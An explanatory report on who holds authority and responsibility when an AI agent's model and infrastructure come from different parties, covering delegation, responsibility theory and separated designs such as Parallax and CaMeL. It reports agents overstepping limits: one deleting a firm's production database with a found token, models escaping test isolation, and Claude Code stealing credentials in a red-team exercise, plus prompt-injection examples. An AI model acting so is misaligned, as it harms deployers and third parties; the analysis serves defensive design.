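# Authority and responsibility when an AI agent's reasoning and its infrastructure are separate components

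## The parts of an AI agent, and what authority and responsibility mean

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses actions to carry out a task. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer and waits, an agent can file a form, edit a document, run a program or make a payment. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person.

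A language model cannot run this loop alone. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) points out that the model needs other software to carry information from one call to the next and to act on anything outside itself, and that only the combination is an agent. Much of the difficulty about authority and responsibility arises because several organisations may supply the parts and yet another party may deploy the agent.

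### Four components and an expense report

Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model interprets the task and proposes what to do next. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. Tools are the services and applications the model can use, such as email, a calendar or expense software. The environment is where the agent runs, along with the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The same agent can reach different data on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

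Anthropic gives the example of an employee using its Claude Cowork product who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The post describes the steps but doesn't specify who provides each part, so the right-hand column below lists the providers one would expect in an ordinary office.

| Step | Component at work | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: transcribe each photo, pull out amount and vendor, choose a category, submit | Model | The company that trained it |
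| Apply the house rules, such as flagging anything over a hundred dollars or asking the user before submitting | Harness | The maker of the agent product, with settings from the employer or the user |
| Act: enter the claim in the expense system | Tool | A software vendor, under contract with the employer |
| Observe: the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly cap, and the model, lacking the cap, proposes to look up the expense policy | Tool, harness and model | As above |
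| The user agrees, and the agent opens the policy on the shared drive | Environment | The employer's IT department |
| Adjust: revise the plan in light of the policy and carry on | Model | The company that trained it |

In this report, the *developer* makes the model or the agent, the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to work (here the employer), and the *user* is the person who gives it tasks. An *approval* is a person's decision to let a proposed action or plan go ahead, such as the employee's "yes" to opening the policy. In this example, Anthropic is the developer of both the model and the product around it. This is common, but the developer's role can also be split between two firms. For example, Anysphere makes the programming assistant Cursor, which can run on a model from Anthropic.

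### What "harness" refers to

Engineers mostly use the word more broadly than Anthropic does. Gertler and colleagues use it for the whole software layer between the model and its environment, including memory, tool interfaces, permissions, logging, the code that retries failed steps, and the sandbox, which enforces limits on the files, networks and processes the agent can access. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026), which compares 70 publicly available agent projects, uses the term loosely for all the engineering around an agent other than the language model.

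In this report, the model is the *reasoning component*, and every other part of the agent is *infrastructure*. The infrastructure includes the code that runs the loop, stores state, holds credentials, checks permissions and executes actions. The *harness* is the part of the infrastructure that wraps the model, feeds it context and turns its output into actions.

Anthropic's definition puts instructions and guardrails under one name, but they work quite differently in practice. For example, an agent may have a rule that it must never submit an expense without the user's confirmation. If a company writes the rule into the text that the model reads, the model will probably follow it. If a programmer builds the rule into the harness as a *policy check*, a test that the infrastructure runs before an action to see whether the rules allow it, no expense is submitted until the user clicks a button.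 Gertler and colleagues make the same distinction between written guidance, which is context visible to the model, and mandatory checks, which need a control outside the model's discretion. Some designs go much further and put reasoning and execution in separate programs.

The harness also affects how a given model behaves. On SWE-Bench Mobile, a set of programming tasks, the same model (Claude Opus 4.5) scored 2% in an open-source harness called OpenCode and 12% in Cursor. There were only 50 tasks, so this is roughly one success against six, and the ratio is unreliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised third-party systems. According to Gertler and colleagues, the company later found that the models' propensity to attack systems outside the scope of a test can fall more than 100-fold under the harness and system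 prompt of its commercial products, compared with its research set-up. OpenAI ran that measurement itself, on a single evaluation it developed after the incident. Even if the true reduction is much smaller, the result is a reason not to attribute an agent's conduct to the model alone.

### Principals, authority and delegation

A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf and by whose authority the agent acts. The employee with the receipts and the employer whose money is at stake are both principals. *Authority* is the right to decide or to act. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu trace authority to sources outside any machine: a role, a contract, a statute, or a recognised relationship such as that of parent and child. On their account, an automated system generates no authority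 of its own and can only exercise what a principal has granted.

Most of the text an agent reads therefore has no authority. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A vulnerable model might comply, even though the sender is not a principal and had no right to give the order. In this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model may obey them as if a principal had given them.

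*Delegation* is a principal's grant of limited authority to an agent, or an agent's grant of part of that authority to another agent. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) starts from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty to a delegate, who must perform it for a third party, the obligee. For agents, the paper distinguishes full delegation, under which the agent acts without constraints, from scoped delegation, which covers only some of the delegator's actions or resources, and conditional delegation, which holds only in stated circumstances. These types can be combined. For example, an employee makes a scoped and conditional delegation by letting an agent file receipts from one trip only, and only while each is under a hundred dollars.

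The literature disagrees on whether an AI agent receives anything besides authority when a task is delegated to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Such a transfer is ordinary between people or firms, but *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) argues that an AI system is neither a legal person nor a moral agent, so nobody can transfer moral duties to it. It adds that people and companies can use talk of such a transfer to evade their own duties. Some philosophers dispute this view of AI systems' status, though it matches the present legal position. In this report, delegation therefore covers authority only. *Accountability*, the duty to explain an action to others and bear the consequences, remains with people and organisations,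 as does *liability*, the legal duty to compensate for harm or be punished for it.

### Being able to delete a database, and being allowed to

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Each part of the system came from a different business. The Australian Computer Society's *Gone in 9 seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, the model as Claude Opus 4.6, and the database host as the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS was the deployer. Its founder, Jer Crane, says the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch.

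In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent then found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, on the user's machine. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it used the token to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume. The token was valid, and Railway's system ran the command at once, as it would have for a routine deployment script. Railway offers tokens that work for only one project, but this one gave access to everything in the account.

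The connection gave the agent the ability to delete, but ACS, paraphrasing Crane, describes it as having given the agent "the authority to delete". *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally distinguishes the two. *K* is the set of actions that an agent can technically produce, given its model, tools, credentials and environment; *R* is its assigned role; and *A* is the ceiling on its authority that a principal has declared. The authority in force at any moment lies within *A*, and neither *K* nor *R* can raise that ceiling. Once the agent had the token, deleting the volume was in *K*. It was not part of *R*, which was routine work on a test system, and no one had put it in *A*.

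A request to fix something often implies permission to do what the fix requires, but only within the scope of the task. A programmer told to repair a test system, for example, may restart it without asking. Here the task was in staging and the volume held live customer data, so the implied permission did not extend to the volume.

The distinction also explains a dispute that followed. Critics on social media told Crane that he had allowed the agent too much access, and he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Both sides can be right, because Crane had not authorized the agent to delete anything, but the agent could reach a token that allowed deletion. PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's configuration, but they did not prevent the deletion. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* concludes that such rules do not work as enforceable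 controls.

The request looked proper to Railway because a token is only a stand-in for authority. Bucci and Lu observe that credentials drop most of the conditions and purposes attached to the original grant, so a system can stay within its technical authorisation and still depart from what the principal meant. Techzine reports that the token was intended for a limited function, but the token itself did not contain that limit.

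An agent's authority can change with its circumstances even when its abilities stay the same. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a robot that can work autonomously in a warehouse. If the robot is moved to a care home, it can still do everything it could before, but its permission to work at the same level of autonomy does not carry over.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

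"Responsible for the lost database" can mean several things. Porter and colleagues distinguish these meanings using four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role-responsibility is forward-looking and covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as an engineer's duty to keep backups. People argue about the other three senses after an accident.

*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. An AI system can pass this test, as can a faulty part or a storm.

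*Moral responsibility* requires more. On their account, an event is morally attributable to someone who was a cause of it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also defines moral responsibility by a causal condition and a knowledge condition, but allows that some moral responsibility arises from social norms and expectations and need not involve causation. A minister who resigns over a subordinate's blunder might be an example. When a machine has done harm and no person meets the conditions, philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

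*Legal responsibility* depends on what the law requires for a particular kind of claim. Criminal liability generally requires both the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. For negligence, in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but never sufficient for liability. Their own survey includes a small qualification to the claim that it is necessary, because under vicarious liability an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed, even if the employer didn't cause the harm.

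The three give different answers for the PocketOS deletion. The causes include the model's proposal to delete, the harness that carried it out, the token's excessive permissions, and Railway's decision to let such commands take effect immediately, even though deletions from its own dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. If any one of these had been absent, the data would probably have survived.

The moral answer concerns only the people behind the model and the software, and it depends a good deal on what they could reasonably have foreseen. Crane says he did not know that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the data, a fact "buried" in its documentation. But a company that runs other firms' bookings might be expected to find out where its backups are. Abdelwahab concedes, for Railway's part, that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which level of access to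 choose. Given the two accounts, it is hard to place all of the blame on one side.

The answer could be different again in law. With few exceptions, a contract creates duties only between its parties. A rental firm that lost its reservations would therefore probably seek compensation from PocketOS, with which it had an agreement, even if the cloud provider was a major cause of the loss. PocketOS might in turn have a claim against its suppliers, depending on their terms. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. Railway later recovered the data, which would reduce the harm that anyone could claim for but would not settle who had breached a duty.

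Two questions remain, for this case and for agents in general: who may decide beforehand what the agent does, and who answers for it afterward?

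## Whether goals, planning and the power to act can be held apart

A person can decide beforehand what an agent will do only if the agent's goals can come from outside it. Human goals mostly come from within, and the same person who wants something works out how to get it and does it. Much of the writing on advanced AI describes machines the same way. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, think this description is misleading. They see agency as a set of capacities that different sources can supply.

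*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) gives some support to the idea that goals, planning and the power to act can be held apart. It describes agency by seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing, planning, learning from results, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up has several of them to a small degree. But Chai and Railton also hold that the capacities work as a connected whole, and that systems become more intelligent by acting and comparing the results with what they expected. If so, it may be possible to separate the capacities, but doing so may make the system less capable.

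### Four features of an agent

*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a shorter list of four features. *Goals* are what the agent is trying to achieve. *Implementation capacity* is the ability to act in the world. *Situational awareness* is an understanding of the world that bears on the goals, and *planning capacity* is the ability to choose actions that further those goals. Someone who wants a cup of tea has a goal, has hands and legs to act with, knows where the kettle is, and plans to go downstairs and put it on. An agent is *unitary* if these features are practically inseparable, as they are in a person. The essay argues that unitary agents are only a special case and describes several ways to split the features between two parties.

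| Arrangement | One party supplies | The other supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning advisor | Goals, awareness, implementation | Planning | A coach; a chatbot that suggests what to do |
| Planning oracle | Goals, implementation | Awareness, planning | Management consultants; a company's board |
| Agentic tool | Goals, and the wider thinking behind the task | Implementation, with some local planning and awareness | A voice assistant that books a restaurant; an employee who builds a website to a brief |
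| Autonomous agent acting for someone | Goals | Everything else | A doctor treating a patient in a coma; the executor of a will |

The expense agent described earlier is closest to the executor. The employee supplies the goal, the model plans, the expense system gives the model a way to act, and the shared drive supplies some of the awareness. The essay's word for whatever joins the parts is *scaffolding*, which corresponds roughly to the harness.

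Most of these examples involve people, and they show that one party can plan for another's goals, but not that a planner can lack goals altogether. A consultant has ambitions of her own and sets them aside because her profession and contract require it. The law requires something similar of executors and company directors.

The essay describes a source of planning capacity abstractly, as a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a description of an action, which could be written as P(s, g) = a. The goal g is an input to the planner and not part of it, so a person who changes g gets a different plan from the same model. Developers already use language models this way when they call a model with a written goal, which can include instructions about when to consult someone. They can also supply goals in other ways, such as training a second model to approve of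 certain outcomes and telling the planner to seek its approval. Goals can also be implicit in a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and these are presumably much harder to replace than a written goal.

The essay argues that people will, by default, use advanced AI to build systems across this whole range, including systems that give useful plans without having goals in any meaningful sense. It is best read as a description of possible designs, since it does not strongly claim that such systems will be easy to build, efficient or safe. About a year later, one of its authors wrote that it was "asking a lot more questions than it's answering" and that there had been little progress on the answers since.

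### Drexler's role architectures

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler recommends a design he calls an open agency for large, consequential tasks. It is a *role architecture*, in which models fill bounded roles in a larger process and no single model has goals that last across the whole process.

In one of his examples, a company plans and builds a factory. Its staff might give several models a brief and a budget, and the models would return a variety of plans, most of which the staff would discard. Other models would criticise and compare the plans. Managers would choose one, and separate agents would carry out parts of it, each with its own schedule and spending limit. Further systems would monitor the work so that the managers could revise the plan. A model that drafts a ten-year plan would have no further role after returning the draft, and the agent that orders the soil survey would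 not choose the site.

Drexler separates roles, but he says the roles need not belong to separate systems. One very capable model could fill every role under different prompts.

He claims that this arrangement can safely use models that only "usually do approximately what humans intend". A unitary agent might hide its plans or resist a change of goal, and people might get only one chance to set its goals correctly. In an open agency, a planning model responds to whatever goal the prompt contains. It has to write its plan in a form that other components can carry out, which makes the plan easier to inspect, and evaluators can reject a poorly explained plan. Work proceeds in small steps with limited time and money. A badly aligned model can still make a bad proposal, but the proposal has to get past the critics and managers, and even then it controls only a small step.

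Separating the roles helps more if the checks fail independently. Suppose a planner puts a harmful step into one plan in a hundred, and a critic misses one such step in ten. If their errors are unrelated, a harmful step gets through in one plan in a thousand. If the critic is the same model and tends to miss the same harmful steps, the rate could stay close to one in a hundred. Drexler asks for diverse and independent evaluators, but separating the roles doesn't guarantee that the evaluators will be diverse or independent.

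Memory can also weaken the separation. A model that starts each task afresh can't pursue a project of its own from one task to the next, but many current agents keep notes between sessions, and those notes can preserve a goal. People can read the notes, though they can't read a model's parameters.

### Speed, competition and tool AI

The best-known objection is that such designs will lose to agents that plan and act without pausing in between. It began as a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI should be a "tool". A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the answer, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent also executes the action.

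Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people who build and buy AI face pressure to choose agents over tools, because tools would be inferior on two counts. One is economic. If human review takes up a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can therefore at most double its speed. As the machine improves, the human's share of the delay grows, and so does the gain from removing the human. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the human's choices once added strength, but from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

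Branwen also argues that agents have an advantage in intelligence, because a system learns better when it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and what to try next. AlphaGo, the Go program, learned first from records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. A second argument is that an agent can always refrain from acting and just report its conclusions, so with enough data to learn when to refrain, it should do at least as well as any tool.

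AI companies are under clear economic pressure to make their models more agentic. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, observes that they are doing so because users want it and it makes business sense. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing agents, although "exploring" may not mean much.

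Drexler concedes that a unitary agent may be both efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or board games. His design is for projects that combine many skills over a long period, where review takes a small share of the time. If managers spend one week reviewing plans for a two-year project, *h* is about 1% and removing them saves almost no time. If AI shortens the rest of the work to a month, the same week is nearly a fifth of the total, so removing them saves proportionally more. One commenter on Drexler's essay guesses that running the models with the extra checking would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware, and expects buyers only where users will be accountable for bad results.

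Commercial pressure may not decide the outcome alone. In the discussion of *Agency is not a natural kind*, a 2020s LessWrong essay on how far "agency" is a useful label, its author answers a similar objection by saying that people in companies also act on status, reputation and concern for others, so market incentives are only part of the explanation. This is a reasonable caution, but it gives no reason to expect a safer outcome, and the author doesn't claim that it does. A successful open agency also wouldn't stop anyone else from building a unitary agent. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* notes that this danger exists whether or not tools are among the components, and quotes Drexler as saying that he assumes such concerns are important.

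The argument about intelligence is a weaker objection to separation than it looks. Many of the "actions" Branwen lists, such as attending to one part of an image, take place inside the computation or the training and require no access to outside resources such as a bank account. A program that learned Go by playing itself can still be limited to recommending moves. More importantly, the objection applies mainly to separating planning from acting, and much less to supplying goals from outside. A driverless taxi plans and steers in one integrated system, but the passenger still chooses the destination.

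### Parts that form an agent together

*Decomposing Agency* assumes that separate parts can combine into an agent. The worry is that the combined system will pursue a goal that no person gave it. In the discussion under that essay, one contributor describes an oracle, which only answers questions, connected to an actuator, which carries out the answers. Used for something like content recommendation, the pair could produce harmful distortions even with no drive to preserve itself and little awareness of its situation. Even a route planner can have similar effects, with human drivers as the actuators. Branwen notes that when many people follow the same app, they change the traffic it was meant to predict, and routes that are best for each driver can slow traffic across a whole area.

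Commenters on Drexler's essay make the same objection. One mentions misaligned corporations made up of good people, and says the goals of corporations and ant colonies can be notoriously hard to change. Another sees strong pressure within an open agency towards ever larger budgets. A defender of the design answers that models leave records and that people will stop using a model once they catch it deceiving them, but this misses the objection because the critic had already assumed that each component was honest.

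A better test is whether feedback selects a system's outputs for their effects. An oracle's answer affects the world if someone acts on it, but that alone doesn't make the oracle an agent, because nothing selected the answer for its effects. That changes if software measures the effects and keeps whatever raises a score. A recommendation system that promotes whatever got the most clicks last week can end up favouring outrage, even though no one in the company chose that goal. The ordinary agent loop is also a feedback loop, so dividing it into parts gives no assurance, by itself, about what the whole will pursue.

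### Planners with goals of their own

*Decomposing Agency* raises a further difficulty, which it calls ulterior motives. In the notation above, the plan might depend on *s*, *g* and some preference *h* that the user did not supply and cannot see. The essay argues that a planner free of such motives is possible in principle, since people can work out how to burgle a house without wanting to burgle it. It acknowledges that developers may find it hard to train a strong general planner without introducing goals by accident, and that some might insert them on purpose. It treats fixed limits, such as never suggesting anything illegal, as much less of a concern, because they are unlikely to turn into a search for power.

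Language models make the accidental route easy to imagine. Branwen considered a tool with dangerous drives mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Drexler accepts that language models can take on characters that threaten people, but again argues that roles and bounded tasks would limit the damage.

A planner can also cause trouble without any motive of its own. *Tools want to become agents* describes a controller asking a tool for the best plan that uses the controller's resources. The tool is itself a very effective resource, so the best plan may well be to let it act as an agent. The controller can refuse, but must then give up a plan that looks better than the alternatives.

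In practice, according to Chai and Railton, people still set most of the end goals of AI systems, while the systems form sub-goals and carry out plans. At PocketOS, a person set the task, and the agent came up with the step of deleting a volume.

Letting a person choose among finished plans only partly solves this. Another commenter on Drexler's essay calculates that picking one proposal out of four billion conveys about 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about what the chooser wants, while a serious proposal takes kilobytes. By the same reasoning, a manager who picks one of eight plans conveys three bits. This somewhat understates the manager's influence, since a single bit can decide whether the factory gets built. Still, the planner determines nearly everything else, so the commenter suggests giving feedback over many rounds instead.

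### Supplying a goal and having the right to supply it

The theory establishes a modest but useful point about authority. Planning ability does not have to come with a fixed set of ends, so the system that works out how to do something need not also decide what is worth doing. A person can decide that, even when the planner is more capable than the person and even when one fast system both plans and acts.

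A model that accepts its goal as text is open to prompt injection, so the goal may come from an attacker instead of the employer, and the four-part scheme doesn't distinguish between them. The scheme also doesn't specify which sub-goals a principal has allowed. A written goal can't settle that alone, so some engineers put the power to act in a separate program, and the model has to request actions from it.

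## Separating the component that reasons from the component that acts

For about fifty years, operating systems have separated decisions from the power to carry them out. In Hydra, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 1970s, ordinary programs could decide which job should run next, but only the core of the system could switch the processor from one job to another. Its designers called the choice *policy* and the code that carries it out *mechanism*. A badly written scheduling program might make poor choices, but it couldn't take over the machine.

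In a separated agent, the model plays roughly the same role as that scheduling program, since it chooses and other software acts. But people who build agents now mostly use "policy" for the rules about what an agent may do, and they keep those rules in the infrastructure, out of the model's reach. Keeping the rules apart from the code that enforces them also lets an insurer, for example, raise a limit from £10 million to £12 million without anyone rewriting that code.

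The *reference monitor*, a concept from the same decade, sets a standard for enforcement. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, describe it as a mechanism that every security-relevant access must pass through. Other programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small or orderly enough for people to evaluate. A written instruction to a model fails this standard because the model can disregard it.

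OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, later applied the same reasoning in a design that agent builders now copy. It splits its work between a process with few privileges, which handles network traffic, and a privileged process, which controls logins. An attacker who takes over the first process doesn't gain the powers of the second. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies this design to agents. The model reads emails, web pages and documents from strangers, so it is the part an attacker is most likely to reach and should have the least power to act.

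### A £15 million property and a £10 million limit

O'Reilly's *Human-in-the-Loop becomes an operational bottleneck* describes a separated agent that underwrites commercial property insurance in London. The limits of the agent's authority are set in a machine-readable contract that it can neither read nor change. The program that enforces the contract, which the article calls the runtime, is part of the infrastructure.

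The model reads the documents for a property, writes an explanation in ordinary language, and fills in a *typed proposal*, a form in which each field accepts only a certain kind of value. The article's sample code has fields for the insured value, the premium, the industry, a justification and the model's confidence. The runtime uses the value, premium and industry to decide whether the proposal may go ahead. It keeps the justification for auditors, but the text can't change the result, however persuasive it is. Low confidence can send a proposal to a person, but no level of confidence exempts a proposal from the runtime's checks.

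In this case the property is worth £15 million and the contract caps the agent's authority at £10 million. The runtime compares the two numbers, blocks the quote and escalates the case to a senior underwriter, who can override, modify or abandon the proposal. Even an override has to pass another check that circumstances haven't changed too much since the model took its snapshot of the data. For a £2 million property within the contract's other terms, the runtime would issue the quote without involving the underwriter. It would refuse a request to transfer funds, which the agent's contract doesn't cover. In each case it records the data the model was given, the result of the check and what happened next.

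This does limit the agent, but the runtime checks only the value that the model wrote in the form. If the model misread the documents and entered £1.5 million for a property worth more than £10 million, the proposal would pass. The check guarantees only that no proposal declaring more than £10 million goes through automatically. To guarantee more, the infrastructure would need to get the property's value from a source other than the model, such as the insurer's own valuation records.

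The runtime also stores a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the text that states the agent's mission, and rejects any proposal whose hash doesn't match. The O'Reilly article claims too much in saying that this catches a prompt injection that changes the agent's objective. The check would catch a change to the stored text, but an injected instruction can lead the model to ignore that text without changing it, and the hash would then match as usual. The contract's limits would still apply, and they are the stronger protection.

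### What drives the loop and what can act

Separated designs differ in what chooses the next step and what is able to carry it out. The table gives the main types.

| Design | What chooses the next step | What can carry it out | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained agent | The model, after each result | Tools and commands inside a restricted environment | Limits on files, networks and credentials |
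| Program that consults a model | Code that a programmer wrote in advance | The program | The program's own branches |
| Isolated processes | The model, in a process with no tools | A separate engine process | Rules, classifiers, a second model and, rarely, a person |
| Single-use authorization | The model, through a typed proposal | Execution software that requires a new token each time | Fixed checks of the mandate, limits and current rules |
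| Planner and interpreter | A program that a model writes before it sees outside data | The interpreter | Checks on the origin of each value |

A contained agent is closest to the ordinary agent loop. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes containment in Claude Cowork, the product from the expense example. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders the user has chosen. The user's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a token with narrower permissions that lasts for one session. The model can run commands inside the virtual machine without approval for each one, because the boundary limits the damage they can do.

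Anthropic has good evidence that training the model isn't enough. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious request that looked like routine work, and the model stole credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, its source gave the model's defences nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have prevented the theft.

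*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general description that fits most of these designs. A *probabilistic execution plane* contains the model, whose output can vary even when the input doesn't. A *deterministic control plane* contains the scheduler, permission checks, logs and recovery code, which give the same result whenever the inputs and rules are the same. When a programmer asks Claude Code to refactor a function (restructure it without changing what it does), the control plane checks that the directory is within the project, loads the project's notes, splits the request into subtasks, determines which file changes need the user's confirmation, and writes a record. The model understands the code and writes the new version.

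The two planes are harder to separate than this example implies. Splitting a request in ordinary language into subtasks normally takes a model, so at least one step in the list probably belongs in the other plane. Lin and colleagues also note that engineers use AI for about 60% of their work but can fully delegate only 0–20% of tasks, and they treat this gap as a structural effect of the two planes. The gap could just as easily exist because models still make too many mistakes. Their paper is a conceptual survey without experiments of its own, and is most useful for its vocabulary.

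A developer can go further and let ordinary code control the loop. Lin and colleagues cite a framework called "Blueprint First, Model Second", in which programmers write the procedure as code and the model works inside it. An expense program built this way might open each receipt, call the model to choose a category, and submit the claim if the amount is under a hundred dollars. The model could choose the wrong category, but it couldn't decide to read the shared drive. The drawback is that the program can handle only situations its programmers foresaw.

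### Parallax

Parallax, which Fokou published in April 2026, leaves planning to the model but removes its ability to act. The model runs in an *agent process* that cannot access files or run commands, and can connect only to the model provider and a second process, the *engine*. The engine holds the tools and carries out the actions. The two processes share no memory. Each time the system starts, the agent process tries several things it shouldn't be able to do, such as writing a file on the host computer. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not run.

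The engine passes each proposed action through up to four stages of checks. Fixed rules allow or deny actions by type and location, for example by blocking access to stored keys. If those rules don't settle the case, the engine applies a list of 37 patterns typical of dangerous actions and a small trained classifier. Uncertain cases go to a different language model from the agent's own, and cases this model can't decide go to the user. If a check crashes or the user doesn't answer in time, the engine blocks the action. Before it deletes or overwrites a file, it saves a copy so the user can undo the change.

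Fokou's principle is that the part that acts should be unable to reason. Parallax doesn't quite follow it, because its engine calls a language model to judge difficult actions. This seems unavoidable if the system is to handle such actions at all. But the judging model receives only the proposed action and its contents, not the conversation that may have misled the agent's model. Parallax also combines different kinds of checks, on the theory that any text that gets past a language model probably won't get past a list of patterns too. Drexler's open agency needs the same independence between checks.

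### Single-use authority for payments

Authority-inference separation, the design that Gong and colleagues propose for finance, concentrates on the moment when a proposal becomes an action. The model writes a *financial action intent*, a typed proposal that states the amount, asset, recipient and payment route, together with the mandate the agent is acting under and the person accountable for it. A separate control program checks these against the current rules and either denies the request, with a reason code, or issues a token. The software that makes the payment then checks the token itself. In slightly simplified notation:

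Execute(*I*, *t*) = 1 if and only if Verify(*τ*) = 1, Bind(*τ*, *h*(*I*)) = 1, *t* < *T* and Unused(*n*) = 1

Here *I* is the proposal, *τ* the token, *h*(*I*) a hash of the proposal, *t* the current time, *T* the token's expiry time, and *n* a number that the system accepts only once. The token must be genuine, match this proposal exactly, be unexpired, and be unused. If the recipient changes after the check, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails.

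This prevents a problem with ordinary checks. When a program checks a payment and sends it in a later step, something can alter the payment in between. At PocketOS, a token of this kind would have worked for deleting the volume only if the control program had approved that specific deletion.

### CaMeL and untrusted data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals directly with prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from emails and documents but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

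Suppose an employee asks the agent to pay the invoice that arrived this morning. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, has the reading model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, the instruction may mislead the reading model, but that model cannot add a step to the program. It could still return the wrong account number, so the interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. A rule can then block payment to an account number whose only source is an email from outside the company.

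Fokou objects that in designs with two models, the planning model can still both reason and act. In CaMeL, as *CaMeLoT* describes it, only the interpreter calls the tools, so the objection doesn't apply. CaMeL also protects the plan from what the agent reads, but the planning model still decides the whole sequence of actions, so its mistakes matter as much as they would in any other agent.

### How well the designs perform in tests

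Fokou tested Parallax by sending harmful actions directly to the engine, as if an attacker had full control of the model. Gong and colleagues ran 48 scripted cases in four areas of finance: 36 attacks, eight valid requests, and four payments for services that never arrived. They compared their design with an agent that could pay directly and with a "prompt policy" version that made common checks before payment but had no single-use token.

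| System | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Parallax, default settings | 3 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Parallax, strictest settings | 0 of 280 | 18 of 50 |
| Finance agent with direct access | 36 of 36 | 0 of 8 |
| Finance agent with prompt policy | 20 of 36 | 0 of 8 |
| Authority-inference separation | 0 of 36 | 0 of 8 |

The finance results follow almost directly from the designs. The prompt-policy version failed on out-of-date rules, injected overrides, changes made after the check, and repeated use of an approval, which it had no way to prevent. No live model took part, so 20 out of 36 isn't an estimate of how often a real model breaks its instructions, as Gong and colleagues clearly state. The test shows that the mechanism does what its designers specified, but eight valid requests are too few to show how often it would obstruct ordinary business.

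The Parallax figures are more informative, but they still make the system look better than it is. Fokou built the system, wrote the test cases and, after early runs exposed gaps, added rules and 17 patterns before producing the final results. Some of the successes are therefore on cases that helped shape the rules. An outside team with new attacks would probably get more than three past the default settings. The system blocked none of the 50 legitimate actions, but if those were a random sample of normal work, the true rate of such blocks could still be around 6%.

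Fokou also ran the attacks through live models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request with or without the engine's checks, so this test couldn't show any benefit from the architecture. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did comply in a brief manual trial. Fokou treats the architecture as a safeguard in case a model's training fails, which is reasonable given how often Claude complied in Anthropic's exercise. The safeguard's value depends on how often such failures happen in practice, which these tests don't measure.

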